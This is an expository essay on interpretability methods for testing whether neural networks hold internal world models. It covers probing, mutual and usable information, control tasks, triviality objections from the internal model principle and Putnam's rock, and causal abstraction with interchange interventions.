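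Only code A has its own update rule. It is the two-state machine that alternates between "slope" and "level", so its bit flips at every step. Code B gives phases 0 and 1 the same bit value, but the bit stays the same when phase 0 moves to 1 and flips when phase 1 moves to 2. The bit's current value therefore doesn't determine its next value.

Probing accuracy and mutual information are the same for both codes, because swapping the names of phases 1 and 2 turns code A into code B. Both scores depend only on how often each phase occurs with each stored value, regardless of what the phases are called. Phases 1 and 2 have different places in the road's cycle, but neither score takes that into account.

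| What the network stores | Bits about the phase | Best accuracy in naming the phase | Update rule of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 25% | Yes, trivially |
| Odd or even (code A) | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| First or second half (code B) | 1 | 50% | No |
| Uphill, level or downhill | 1.5 | 75% | No |
| The phase | 2 | 100% | Yes |

A higher score does not bring a code closer to having an update rule. A network that stores the slope scores higher than code A on both measures, but its code has no update rule because "level" can be followed by either a climb or a descent. Code A is an exact quotient despite its mediocre score. A code that stores nothing is also a quotient, though a useless one, so anyone who claims to have found a quotient in a network should also report how many bits it preserves.

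Comparing successive moments helps only partly. Code A's present value determines its next value, while code B's present value carries no information about its next one. But the last two values of code B determine the phase, like the window of readings in Takens's theorem, whereas code A's values only ever show whether the phase is odd or even. Code B is therefore more useful to a network that keeps a record, and code A to one that has to continue from its present state alone.

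### What a layer can add

The *data-processing inequality* states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. If a network computes its hidden state Z from its input X alone, and X comes from the world W, then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X),

where I stands for mutual information. Whatever someone can infer about the world from Z, they could also infer from X by computing Z first. *Information mechanics* (2026) applies the inequality to this chain from world to observation to internal representation, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves a version for successive layers of a deterministic network. For example, the present slope carries 1.5 bits about the phase. If a feedforward network receives only the present slope, none of its layers can carry more. A recurrent network can reach two bits because it has also received earlier slopes.

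A complete record of the input has at least as much mutual information with the world as anything a network computes from that input, so mutual information cannot show that the network has inferred anything from it.

Reversible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged, as *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) notes, but it can make a variable much easier or harder to read. Let x and y be the coordinates of the tip of the dial's hand, so that twelve o'clock is (0, 1) and three o'clock is (1, 0). A linear probe cannot reliably tell the even phases (twelve and six) from the odd ones (three and nine), because no straight line separates the two pairs. Suppose a later layer stores x² − y² and x + y instead. These two numbers still determine the phase, so the hidden state still carries two bits. But x² − y² is −1 in even phases and 1 in odd ones, so a linear probe can now tell them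 apart.

(Reversible recoding does not affect the structural criterion either, unless researchers limit the maps they accept.)

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues demonstrated the effect on images of handwritten digits in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They trained one network on the top halves of the images and another on the bottom halves, using a popular objective meant to maximize the mutual information between the two outputs. Both networks were reversible by design, so the true mutual information could not change during training. Yet a linear classifier got better at recognizing digits from the output for the top halves, and surpassed the roughly 85 per cent accuracy it achieved on raw pixels. Tschannen and colleagues then trained a reversible network of the same design to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, and accuracy fell well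 below that of raw pixels, although the mutual information was still the same.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

Probe accuracy depends on both how a network stores a variable and what the probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure the probe's contribution. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model.

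In the *control task*, every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because these tags have nothing to do with language, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on real tags may therefore reflect a more powerful probe rather than better access to grammar. With 10 hidden units, the network still reached 97.2 per cent on real tags, but its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6 per cent.

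Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe guess their part of speech.

Selectivity would not distinguish code A from code B, because swapping the names of phases 1 and 2 also leaves the control accuracy unchanged when we average over all random labellings of the phases. Control tasks test whether a probe's accuracy is due to the network or to the probe itself, not whether the stored variable has an update rule.

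### The strongest probe or the simplest?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the preference for simple probes. They treated probing as estimating the mutual information between a hidden state and a label. Subtracting a probe's average error in bits from the initial uncertainty about the label gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, so they argued that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. On this view, the distinction between a hidden state that "encodes" grammar and a probe that "learned" it doesn't matter.

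They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorization is part of knowing a language.

They acknowledge an awkward consequence of their position. If a language model never gives two sentences the same hidden states, we can in principle recover each sentence from its hidden states. By the data-processing inequality, the hidden states then carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about the model.

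Pimentel and colleagues instead measured how much the language model BERT adds to fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Their best probes reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, it did 0.13 bits worse, although the true gain can't be negative, since BERT's hidden states determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. They attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data and conclude that researchers should work out how to measure "ease of extraction".

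Earlier work had only assumed that different sentences give different hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar statement for standard transformer language models. If a model's weights start at random values and its components are smooth enough, then with probability one, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last position. This holds before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same hidden state. They argue that when a probe fails, the information is still in the hidden state.

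A transformer with random weights keeps all the information its input text contains about the road, so high mutual information cannot be evidence that a transformer has learned anything about the road. The information may still be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues needed a specialized search algorithm, with access to one layer's hidden states at every position, to recover 20-token prompts from a small model. The algorithm succeeded every time and took 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty.

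### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that takes this work into account. They start with a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules an observer may use, such as all linear probes. The *V-entropy* of Y given X is the lowest average error, in bits, that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. *V-information*, or usable information, is the reduction in error that X brings:

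I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest error without X. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as an example. Someone with unlimited computing power can decrypt the messages, so they carry as much mutual information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. But an observer who can only read plain text gets almost no usable information until someone decrypts them. Computation can therefore create usable information, so usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality.

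The dial is a small example of the same effect. Let V be the linear probes that output a probability. The best such probe on x and y gives odd and even phases a probability of 50 per cent each, because opposite positions of the hand have the same parity, and any weight on x or y that improves the prediction at one position worsens it at least as much at the opposite one. The usable information about parity is therefore zero, although the mutual information is one bit. After the network computes x² − y², the usable information is also one bit.

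Usable information can reveal something about updates. Xu and colleagues generated videos of digits that move by a fixed rule, so every pair of frames has the same mutual information, however far apart they are. The same is true of the road, whose present phase shares two bits with both the phase one step later and the phase ten steps later. Distant frames are harder to predict, however, and when they let V be a family of neural networks for generating images, usable information recovered the order of frames less than nine steps apart. But this order is a property of the videos and does not show that a network could continue them by itself.

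Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used the theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argue that replacing each sentence with a unique number would preserve the mutual information, but nobody would consider the numbers as useful as BERT's hidden states. They conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. Their method trains one probe on a baseline, such as the network's input layer, and another on the baseline together with a hidden state. The difference between the two probes' performance measures what the hidden state adds. In ELMo, this method reduced the first layer's lead over the second in part-of-speech information from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about word identity.

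For Li and colleagues, a world model is either learned or already present in the input. Conditional probing would measure how many usable bits the hidden state adds to those in the input.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) count the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe that predicts them, so a complicated probe loses some of its advantage. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to whole datasets. They define *epiplexity* as the size of the model that gives the shortest description of the data when computing power is limited. In the Game of Life, where simple rules turn cells on and off, an observer with enough computing power can simulate every cell. A more limited observer does better to learn which kinds of objects form and how they move. These objects resemble an approximate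 quotient because they follow coarser rules of their own. Epiplexity measures how much structure of this kind there is to learn, but it does not identify the structure or test whether a network follows it.

### Probes and controls in recent research

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the field remains divided over whether to use simple or powerful probes. It presents its own results as relative to the decoder it uses, in the spirit of V-information. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) still treats a linear probe's performance as an approximation to mutual information. For the dial, that approximation would be off by one full bit.

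Controls are now standard, and the survey by Barez and colleagues still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, and that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. But assigning random tags to words does not suit every experiment. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count characters, omits this control because its test words never occur in the training set, so memorizing words would not help the probe.

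The original control can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but it appeared to be the most selective in the other tests. The paper questions whether a random task isolates the probe's contribution, since the hidden states may also help with such a task.

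For world models, the most relevant controls are those for variables that change over time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that track a state, such as whether a count is odd or even, or how three objects are arranged. Its control swaps labels between whole sequences, so the labels still change over time as real ones do but belong to the wrong inputs. Control probes were only as accurate as position in the sequence alone would allow, for example 50 per cent for odd and even. Real probes reached at least 99.97 per cent on that task, and 93.83 per cent in the hardest case, a transformer tracking the three objects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe cannot beat the control just by recognizing the position.

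These controls make it much harder to attribute a high score to the probe's own abilities or to regularities in the labels. But the lamp panel would still pass the test with exchanged sequences if the roads started in different phases, because its lamp always matches its own road.

### What a structural test takes from a probe

Probing remains useful partly because it requires only hidden states, labels and a simple classifier, not a rule for how the world changes. Radford and colleagues could find sentiment in their network even though nobody has a rule for how an Amazon reviewer's feelings change.

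A structural test also needs a probe. In the equation g(F(h, u)) = s(g(h)), the map g from hidden states to world states is a probe, and researchers usually have to fit it before they can measure a commutation error. If they test several layers or kinds of map, they can use probe accuracy, which takes little compute to measure, to decide where to look first. They should not discard every layer with a low score, though, since probe accuracy would never exceed 50 per cent in a network that uses code A.

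The probe's mistakes can help distinguish the two codes. With code A, the probe confuses phase 0 with 2 and phase 1 with 3. With code B, it confuses 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. A researcher who knows the order of the phases along the road can check whether two phases that the probe confuses are always followed by two phases that it also confuses with each other. This is true of code A but not code B, and the check requires no new experiment on the network.

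The probe may confuse phases that the network encodes differently, so the check is worth repeating with a stronger probe. The check also shows only which phases share a code, not how the network gets from one code to the next, so the researcher still needs an open-loop run to find out whether the network flips the bit by itself.

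## Is a structure-preserving map too easy to find?

A pendulum can switch between left and right at each step, just as the four-phase road alternates between slope and level. If we map slopes to "left" and level stretches to "right", the square commutes. The pendulum also keeps swinging without input, so it would pass an open-loop run. Yet it has nothing to do with the road. If matches like this are common, finding one in a trained network may be only weak evidence of an internal model.

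Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, raises this problem for control theory. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists sometimes cite the internal model principle, or Conant and Ashby's theorem, as proof that an intelligent agent needs a model of its world. Thobani mainly objects that these theorems define a model so broadly that the definition covers systems that intuitively contain no model. Thobani wants a better definition, rather than giving up the concept or accepting that internal models are almost everywhere.

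### A spring that follows the ground

Thobani's first example is a bicycle with suspension. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, the controller is the suspension spring, and the plant is the frame. The ground's state consists of its height and the change in height before the next step. This change halves at each step until it is below 0.1, then becomes zero. For example, the heights might be 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and then stay at 0.75. Regulation counts as perfect when the ground is level.

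Each ground height corresponds to exactly one spring length, because higher ground pushes harder on the spring. The spring's length and its change in length therefore correspond one-to-one to the ground's state and follow a matching update rule. But nothing uses the spring to predict the ground, and the spring cannot be run offline. If someone lifts the wheel, the spring extends regardless of the terrain ahead.

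Wonham's theorem covers only the level ground at the end, since it requires perfect regulation for every exosystem state. On level ground, the spring and the running total in a cruise control both copy a constant. The running total keeps its value when its input is zero, but the spring keeps its length only while the ground pushes on it. When the outside world is constant, a researcher has to remove or change the input to reveal this difference, because a constant push also produces a constant length.

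In a version with more movement, based on the four-phase road, a device receives the phase e and computes c' = e + 1. Like the lamp panel, it has the same joint update as the four-phase controller and passes the same formal test. *The Internal Model Principle* points out that the joint update combines all the effects that the environment and the controller have on each other.

The two systems behave differently when someone controls their inputs. Suppose both are in state 2. The device moves to 3 and stops there if its input stays at 2, but the controller continues through 3, 0, 1 and 2 if its error stays at zero.

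Freezing the road itself in phase 2 would also stop the controller at 3, just as a frozen input brought the 29-degree network to rest. The test works only if someone can set the error signal directly. If an engineer builds the subtraction e − c into the controller's casing, that signal is hidden. Seen from outside, the controller then receives e and follows c' = e + 1, just as the device does. In a trained network that receives the phase directly, the error might exist only as an intermediate activation, so knowing the hidden state's update rule F would not be enough to find it.

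### A rock with a clock and a mark

One repair is to require that the exosystem have no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect, which excludes the spring and the input-copying device. Thobani objects that people who cite the principle have not checked whether their cases meet this stronger condition. A more serious problem is that another construction satisfies the condition.

The construction needs a *clock*, which is any component that reliably passes through a sequence of states without repeating one. It also needs a mark that records the exosystem's initial state and never changes. The mark gives the initial state and the clock gives the number of steps since then, which together determine the exosystem's present state. The construction then merges all combinations of clock reading and mark that correspond to the same exosystem state.

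For the four-phase road, a clock reading of 6 with a mark of 1 maps to phase 3, because the road started in phase 1 and has taken six steps. A reading of 3 with a mark of 0 also maps to phase 3, so the two combinations are merged into one state. When the clock advances, both change to combinations that map to phase 0. The merged states therefore follow the road's cycle exactly, although no signal arrives from the road after the start.

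Thobani illustrates this with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it flings the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Later waves never move the rock, so its location serves as the mark, and its radiation serves as the clock. With suitable merging, the rock's states alternate in step with the waves, so by the definition the rock contains a model of them.

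*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* gives an even simpler example. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, model each other by this definition, even though breaking one would not affect the other.

The hammer example shows the importance of a condition that Thobani's summary of the theorem omits. Thobani says internal stability requires the states of the controller and plant to be a function of the exosystem's state. Wonham also requires the joint system to reach these matching states from any starting point. If one wave arrives a step late, the rock stays out of step with the sea forever, whereas the four-phase controller would correct itself at the next step. The rock therefore fails Wonham's condition if mismatched combinations of rock and wave count as possible states. This makes it a clear counterexample to the definition of a model, but less clearly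 one to the theorem. The definition matters more for trained networks because researchers would have to test it directly.

### Newman's objection to pure structure

The worry is much older than the internal model principle. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, responded to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. One of Newman's examples is a society of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, so acquaintance forms a circle.

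Four pebbles can have a circular structure if we choose four pairs of pebbles that form a circle and call the members of each pair "related". In general, any collection can have any structure that its number of members allows. If all we know is that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we have learned at most how many things the world contains. We can learn more from the structure only if the relation is specified.

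Newman considered whether a ban on made-up relations would help. Suppose four objects have the names a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between a and each of the others, and it is real but trivial. A defender of Russell would therefore have to separate important relations from trivial ones. Newman saw no way to do this for objects about which we know nothing else.

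The commuting square avoids the original objection because it uses a definite relation, namely which state follows which when the system runs. But if researchers may merge states however they like, they regain much of the freedom to construct a map that fits.

### Does a rock run every program?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam exploited this freedom in *Representation and Reality* (1988) to attack the idea that having a mind means running the right program. Putnam's argument concerns finite automata, machines with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose we want to show that a rock implements an automaton that alternates between states A and B from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and its states during the other minutes "B". The rock then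 goes through the sequence ABABABA.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that this reproduces only one run of the automaton. An implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that did not occur. If something had disturbed the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state with no label. The automaton may also have states that it didn't enter during those seven minutes, and Putnam's labels don't determine what the rock would do in them.

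However, Chalmers shows that a system with a clock and a permanent mark can meet these demands for every automaton that takes no input. (Chalmers calls the mark a "dial", but it does not turn, unlike the dial in the four-phase example.) Different marks give the system different starting points, so every state of the automaton has a physical counterpart, and the clock makes each transition reliable. Thobani's argument adapts this construction by letting the exosystem set the mark.

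Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Each of their states has only one successor, so they can do little more than run through a sequence and end in a loop. The four-phase road is one of these automata, so a match with it is weak evidence by itself.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open system reproduces a single run over a limited time. A researcher who compared a network with the world on only one recorded run would face the same problem.

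Inputs make the test harder because the next state can then depend on the input. But Chalmers finds that a system that records all its inputs can still pass too easily, because we can map each record to whatever state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. If we added a record and a mark to a machine that always outputs zero, it would then implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and outputs zero regardless of the result.

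A transformer's cache is a record of this kind. Suppose its inputs are commands that move the road one phase forward or back. A map that adds up all the commands in the cache gives the correct phase after every command, so the square commutes exactly. This holds even for a transformer with random weights, as long as different command sequences leave different caches. A similar map exists for any other world that responds to these commands, so if any map is allowed, the criterion cannot show that training produced a model of the road.

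Chalmers's remedy is to describe states as lists of components. Each component must occupy its own physical region, and the system must behave correctly for every combination of component values, including combinations that have never occurred. A system could fake this with a record, but each component would have to store everything that all the components held one step earlier. With three components, the record triples in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. No practical system could do this, though Chalmers remains troubled that an imaginary one could. Requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition might exclude it, but Chalmers does not work out what "uniform" would mean.

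Requiring each variable to have its own separate region may also be too strict. Chalmers notes that computers with virtual memory can store the same component in different places at different times. Trained networks often spread each variable over many units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as "same" or "different". Researchers could not match groups of its units to the variables of a simple algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations. A criterion for networks therefore has to allow some recodings, such as this rotation, but not all of them.

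### Can further requirements exclude the rock?

Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, lists seven kinds of constraint, from causal to pragmatic, that philosophers have proposed against Putnam's argument, and finds none clearly better than the others. Three requirements are especially relevant to internal models.

A model should be causally separate from the process it models, meaning that it keeps running without help from that process. This requirement excludes the spring and the input-copying device but not the rock or the two clocks, which pass because nothing outside affects them. The separation should not have to be complete, because a controller that has drifted off target needs an error signal. Thobani suggests that a weaker degree of separation may be enough.

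**Independent identification** requires that we can tell which state the model is in without looking at the world. The rock seems to fail this test. Thobani defines each of its merged states as the set of all combinations that go with a given wave height, so we would have to look at the sea to know which one the rock is in. A list of all the combinations would avoid this, but the clock never repeats, so the list would be infinite. Unless the combinations in each set have something measurable in common, nobody can use the rock to predict the waves.

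This objection is strong when the world is complicated, because the rule for sorting clock readings would have to compute the world's whole history, but it is much weaker when the world is simple. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* retells the example with a clock that shows only whether an odd or even number of hours has passed. High waves then correspond to "even, beach" and "odd, seabed", and low waves to the other two combinations. Anyone who knows this rule can read the wave from the rock. For the four-phase road, the rule is to add the clock reading to the mark and take the remainder after division by 4, so this version of the rock still meets the requirement.

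A researcher can apply the same requirement to a network by fitting the map g on some data and testing it on later steps of new runs. A map that only lists clock readings would have no entry for a new reading. Restricting g to linear maps would also exclude the odd-even rock if each of its two variables is stored as a single number, because no straight line separates the two pairs of combinations. But this restriction could exclude genuine structure too, because it would stop a researcher from reading odd and even phases off the coordinates of the dial's hand.

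Curtis-Trudel argues that merging states freely is less of a problem than it seems. A pile of playing cards is one deck or 52 cards, depending on what we choose to count, but the answer is not arbitrary once we have chosen. Similarly, whether a system implements a program is a substantial question once we have fixed how to label its states. This is a good reason to choose the class of maps before examining a network. But that choice is not enough to identify a model, because the odd-even rock still matches the waves under a labelling chosen in advance, and the rock is not a model.

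The **use** requirement is that the correspondence should help explain why the system succeeds at something. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this requirement to language models. The standard example comes from the rat's brain, where *place cells* are active when the animal is in particular locations. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to have strong connections. According to several models of route planning, the rat runs this network offline to find the shortest way to a goal. The match between connections and geography then explains why the rat chooses good routes.

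Nothing that the rock does depends on its merged states, so this requirement excludes it. The requirement also excludes some systems that meet the other two, such as a radio-controlled clock in a locked cupboard. The clock keeps running between signals, has a readable display and corrects its errors, but nobody uses it.

The use requirement alone does not reliably exclude the spring, however. In Thobani's example, the frame is steady only when the ground is level, so the spring accomplishes nothing. A better spring that shortened by exactly the height of each bump would keep the frame steady because its length matched the ground. Williams quotes a summary of the philosophical consensus that success must depend on how closely the internal structure resembles the external one. The better spring appears to meet this condition but fails the test of causal separation, so a definition meant to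 exclude both the spring and the rock needs more than one requirement.

A structure that a network uses may also correspond to more than one thing, which can make it unclear which correspondence explains the network's performance. Williams discusses language models whose activations for colour words modestly resemble the arrangement of colours in human perception. The activations may match patterns in how people write about colours, and those patterns may in turn match the colours. The resemblance to perception could then be a by-product, and the match with the text might be enough to explain why the model predicts text well.

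Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, accepts that a bucket of water can be mapped to any program, but argues that this does not threaten computational theories of mind, because such theories should start from abilities like language and planning, which a bucket lacks. That seems right for buckets, but a trained network does have abilities that need explaining, and many maps may fit it. Curtis-Trudel points out that explanations need contrasts. We can explain a laptop's slow sorting by the algorithm it runs only if it is not also running a faster one. Similarly, an internal model can explain why one network succeeds where another fails only if the other network lacks that model.

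### What counts as a usable prediction?

Thobani suggests that the variables in a genuine model must predict the outside process, and that an agent must be able to use these predictions to guide its behaviour, but leaves a fuller account to future work. This proposal would exclude the original rock, but applying it to a network requires several further decisions.

Thobani does not specify how far ahead a prediction must reach. The input-copying device receives phase 2 and computes 3, the correct next phase, so it arguably makes a usable prediction one step ahead. It cannot make a second prediction without a new observation. Thobani mentions the ability to run offline as a possible further requirement but does not say for how long.

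The proposal also allows the agent to be a person. Someone who knows the rule for the odd-even rock could use the rock to decide when to swim, as people use a printed tide table. Thobani accepts that whether something is a model depends partly on who or what uses it. Letting the agent be a person is too generous for trained networks, because a researcher with a probe could then turn any readable hidden state into a model. If the claim is that the network has a model, the network itself has to use it, for example through later layers that read the stored phase.

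Even then, researchers need a test for "use". Li and colleagues' causal completeness condition could serve as one, but only if researchers also check it on hidden states that no ordinary input produces.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adopts three criteria for when an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The merged states of Thobani's rock fail the third criterion because the waves define them, so they can never be wrong. A researcher can make a network's stored phase wrong by setting it to 3 while the road is in phase 1, and a network that relies on it should then act as if the road were in phase 3.

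## Do interventions on the network make the criterion strict enough?

Setting a network's stored phase to 3 while the road is in phase 1 is an *intervention*, a direct change to an internal value that lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The theory of *causal abstraction* bases its criterion on interventions: an algorithm describes a network if changing the network's activations has the effect that the matching change to the algorithm predicts. This is another commuting square, because we should get the same answer whether we change the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the change first and then run the algorithm with it.

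The *alignment map* specifies which part of the network's activations stands for each variable in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, therefore assigns each variable a separate group of activations.

### Swapping one variable between two inputs

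Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes "and", which we can adapt to the four-phase road. Let p be 1 on slopes and 0 on level stretches, and let q be 1 in the second half of the cycle (phases 2 and 3) and 0 in the first. The road goes downhill only when both are 1, so a simple algorithm stores p and q and reports a descent if both are 1. The network has two hidden units,

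h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and reports a descent if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 in phase 2 and at most 1.28 in the other phases, so the network is always right.

A probe would suggest that h₁ stores p. On slopes h₁ is 0.94 or 0.60, and on level stretches it is 0 or −0.34, so p can be read from h₁ without error using a threshold of 0.3.

An *interchange intervention* tests whether the network also uses h₁ the way the algorithm uses p. It takes two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and replaces part of the base's activations with the same part from the source. Let the base be phase 3 and the source phase 2. In the algorithm, p changes from 0 to 1 while q stays at 1, so the output should change to "descent". In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is too low, so the network still outputs "no descent".

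*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The four phases give 16 pairs of base and source. Only this pair fails, so the wrong alignment still scores 94 per cent.

The right alignment is a rotation. The two hidden units hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers p and q exactly. If we do this for both inputs, swap the first number and reapply the original rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs a descent. All 16 swaps now succeed.

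On the four states that the network reaches without intervention, the threshold and the rotation give the same p. They differ only after the swap, which in the first case produced the values 0.60 and 0.94, a pair that no phase produces. The swap also tests whether the network uses the variable, which a probe cannot do.

In larger networks, Geiger and colleagues search for the rotation with gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. They tested this method, *distributed alignment search*, on the *hierarchical equality task* mentioned earlier, which involves comparing two pairs of objects. For an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results, the best rotation reached 100 per cent in the first layer. Alignments with groups of individual units reached at most 73 per cent.

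Even a perfect score may not show what a network has computed. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found activations that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "car" implies "vehicle". A second rotation split these activations almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model was apparently storing both words there rather than the relation between them. The equality variable did not split this way.

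### Any network, any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible function, with a separate one for each layer. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all texts do.
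- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof requires little of the network. The map first recodes a layer so that each number alone identifies the complete hidden state. A swap then combines numbers from two inputs into a mixture that never occurs naturally, so the map can send it to any unused hidden state. The map sends it to one for which the network gives the output that the algorithm prescribes. Such a state always exists because small enough changes in activations don't change the output.

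In the road example, the map would send a mixture of phase 2 in the first number and phase 3 in the second to a state that the network classifies as a descent, because the algorithm requires that result, so the map itself would have computed the "and". Chalmers argued against tricks of this kind that each component would have to store too much information, but the theorem treats activations as real numbers, which can hold unlimited information. The swap was informative in the small example because it produced states that the network never otherwise visits, but an unrestricted map also has the most freedom in those states.

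### Alignments with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it. They used reversible neural networks of various sizes as the flexible maps.

On the equality task, rotations gave the pattern that Geiger and colleagues had found, with much lower scores in the third layer than in the first. A ten-layer reversible network used as the map scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the variables no longer appeared to be in a particular layer. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the trained network with a randomly initialised one, their most complex map still scored above 80 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing.

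The second task Sutter and colleagues used was *indirect object identification*. A language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should continue with "Juana". The algorithm stores one binary variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, available at many stages of training. The alignment reached 100 per cent with randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their scores were lower after training than before.

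These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Because an untrained model can't do it, the map must have supplied the missing ability.

The map needed became simpler during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training, whereas maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to reach, but the eight-layer map's score alone would not show this.

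### Control without explanation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and still defends a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm. Even a contrived map gives someone exact control over the network in the algorithm's terms, but it may lack explanatory value. We usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after further learning. A child who solves the equality task with faces by comparing relations should also be able to solve it with arrows. A map that holds only for the inputs used to find it supports no such prediction. By contrast, the paper cites work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models behave on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

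The paper also likens the theorem to "internal model principles" such as Conant and Ashby's. In each case, successful behaviour guarantees some internal structure, but nothing limits the map that reveals it. The comparison fits Wonham's theorem less well, because Wonham fixes the map in advance as the projection onto the controller's state.

The reply is too reassuring when it reports that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required changes. In Sutter and colleagues' equality experiments, that was true only of an algorithm that stores the first object, which stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues did learn maps for the other algorithms, even on untrained networks, so difficulty of learning is not a dependable safeguard.

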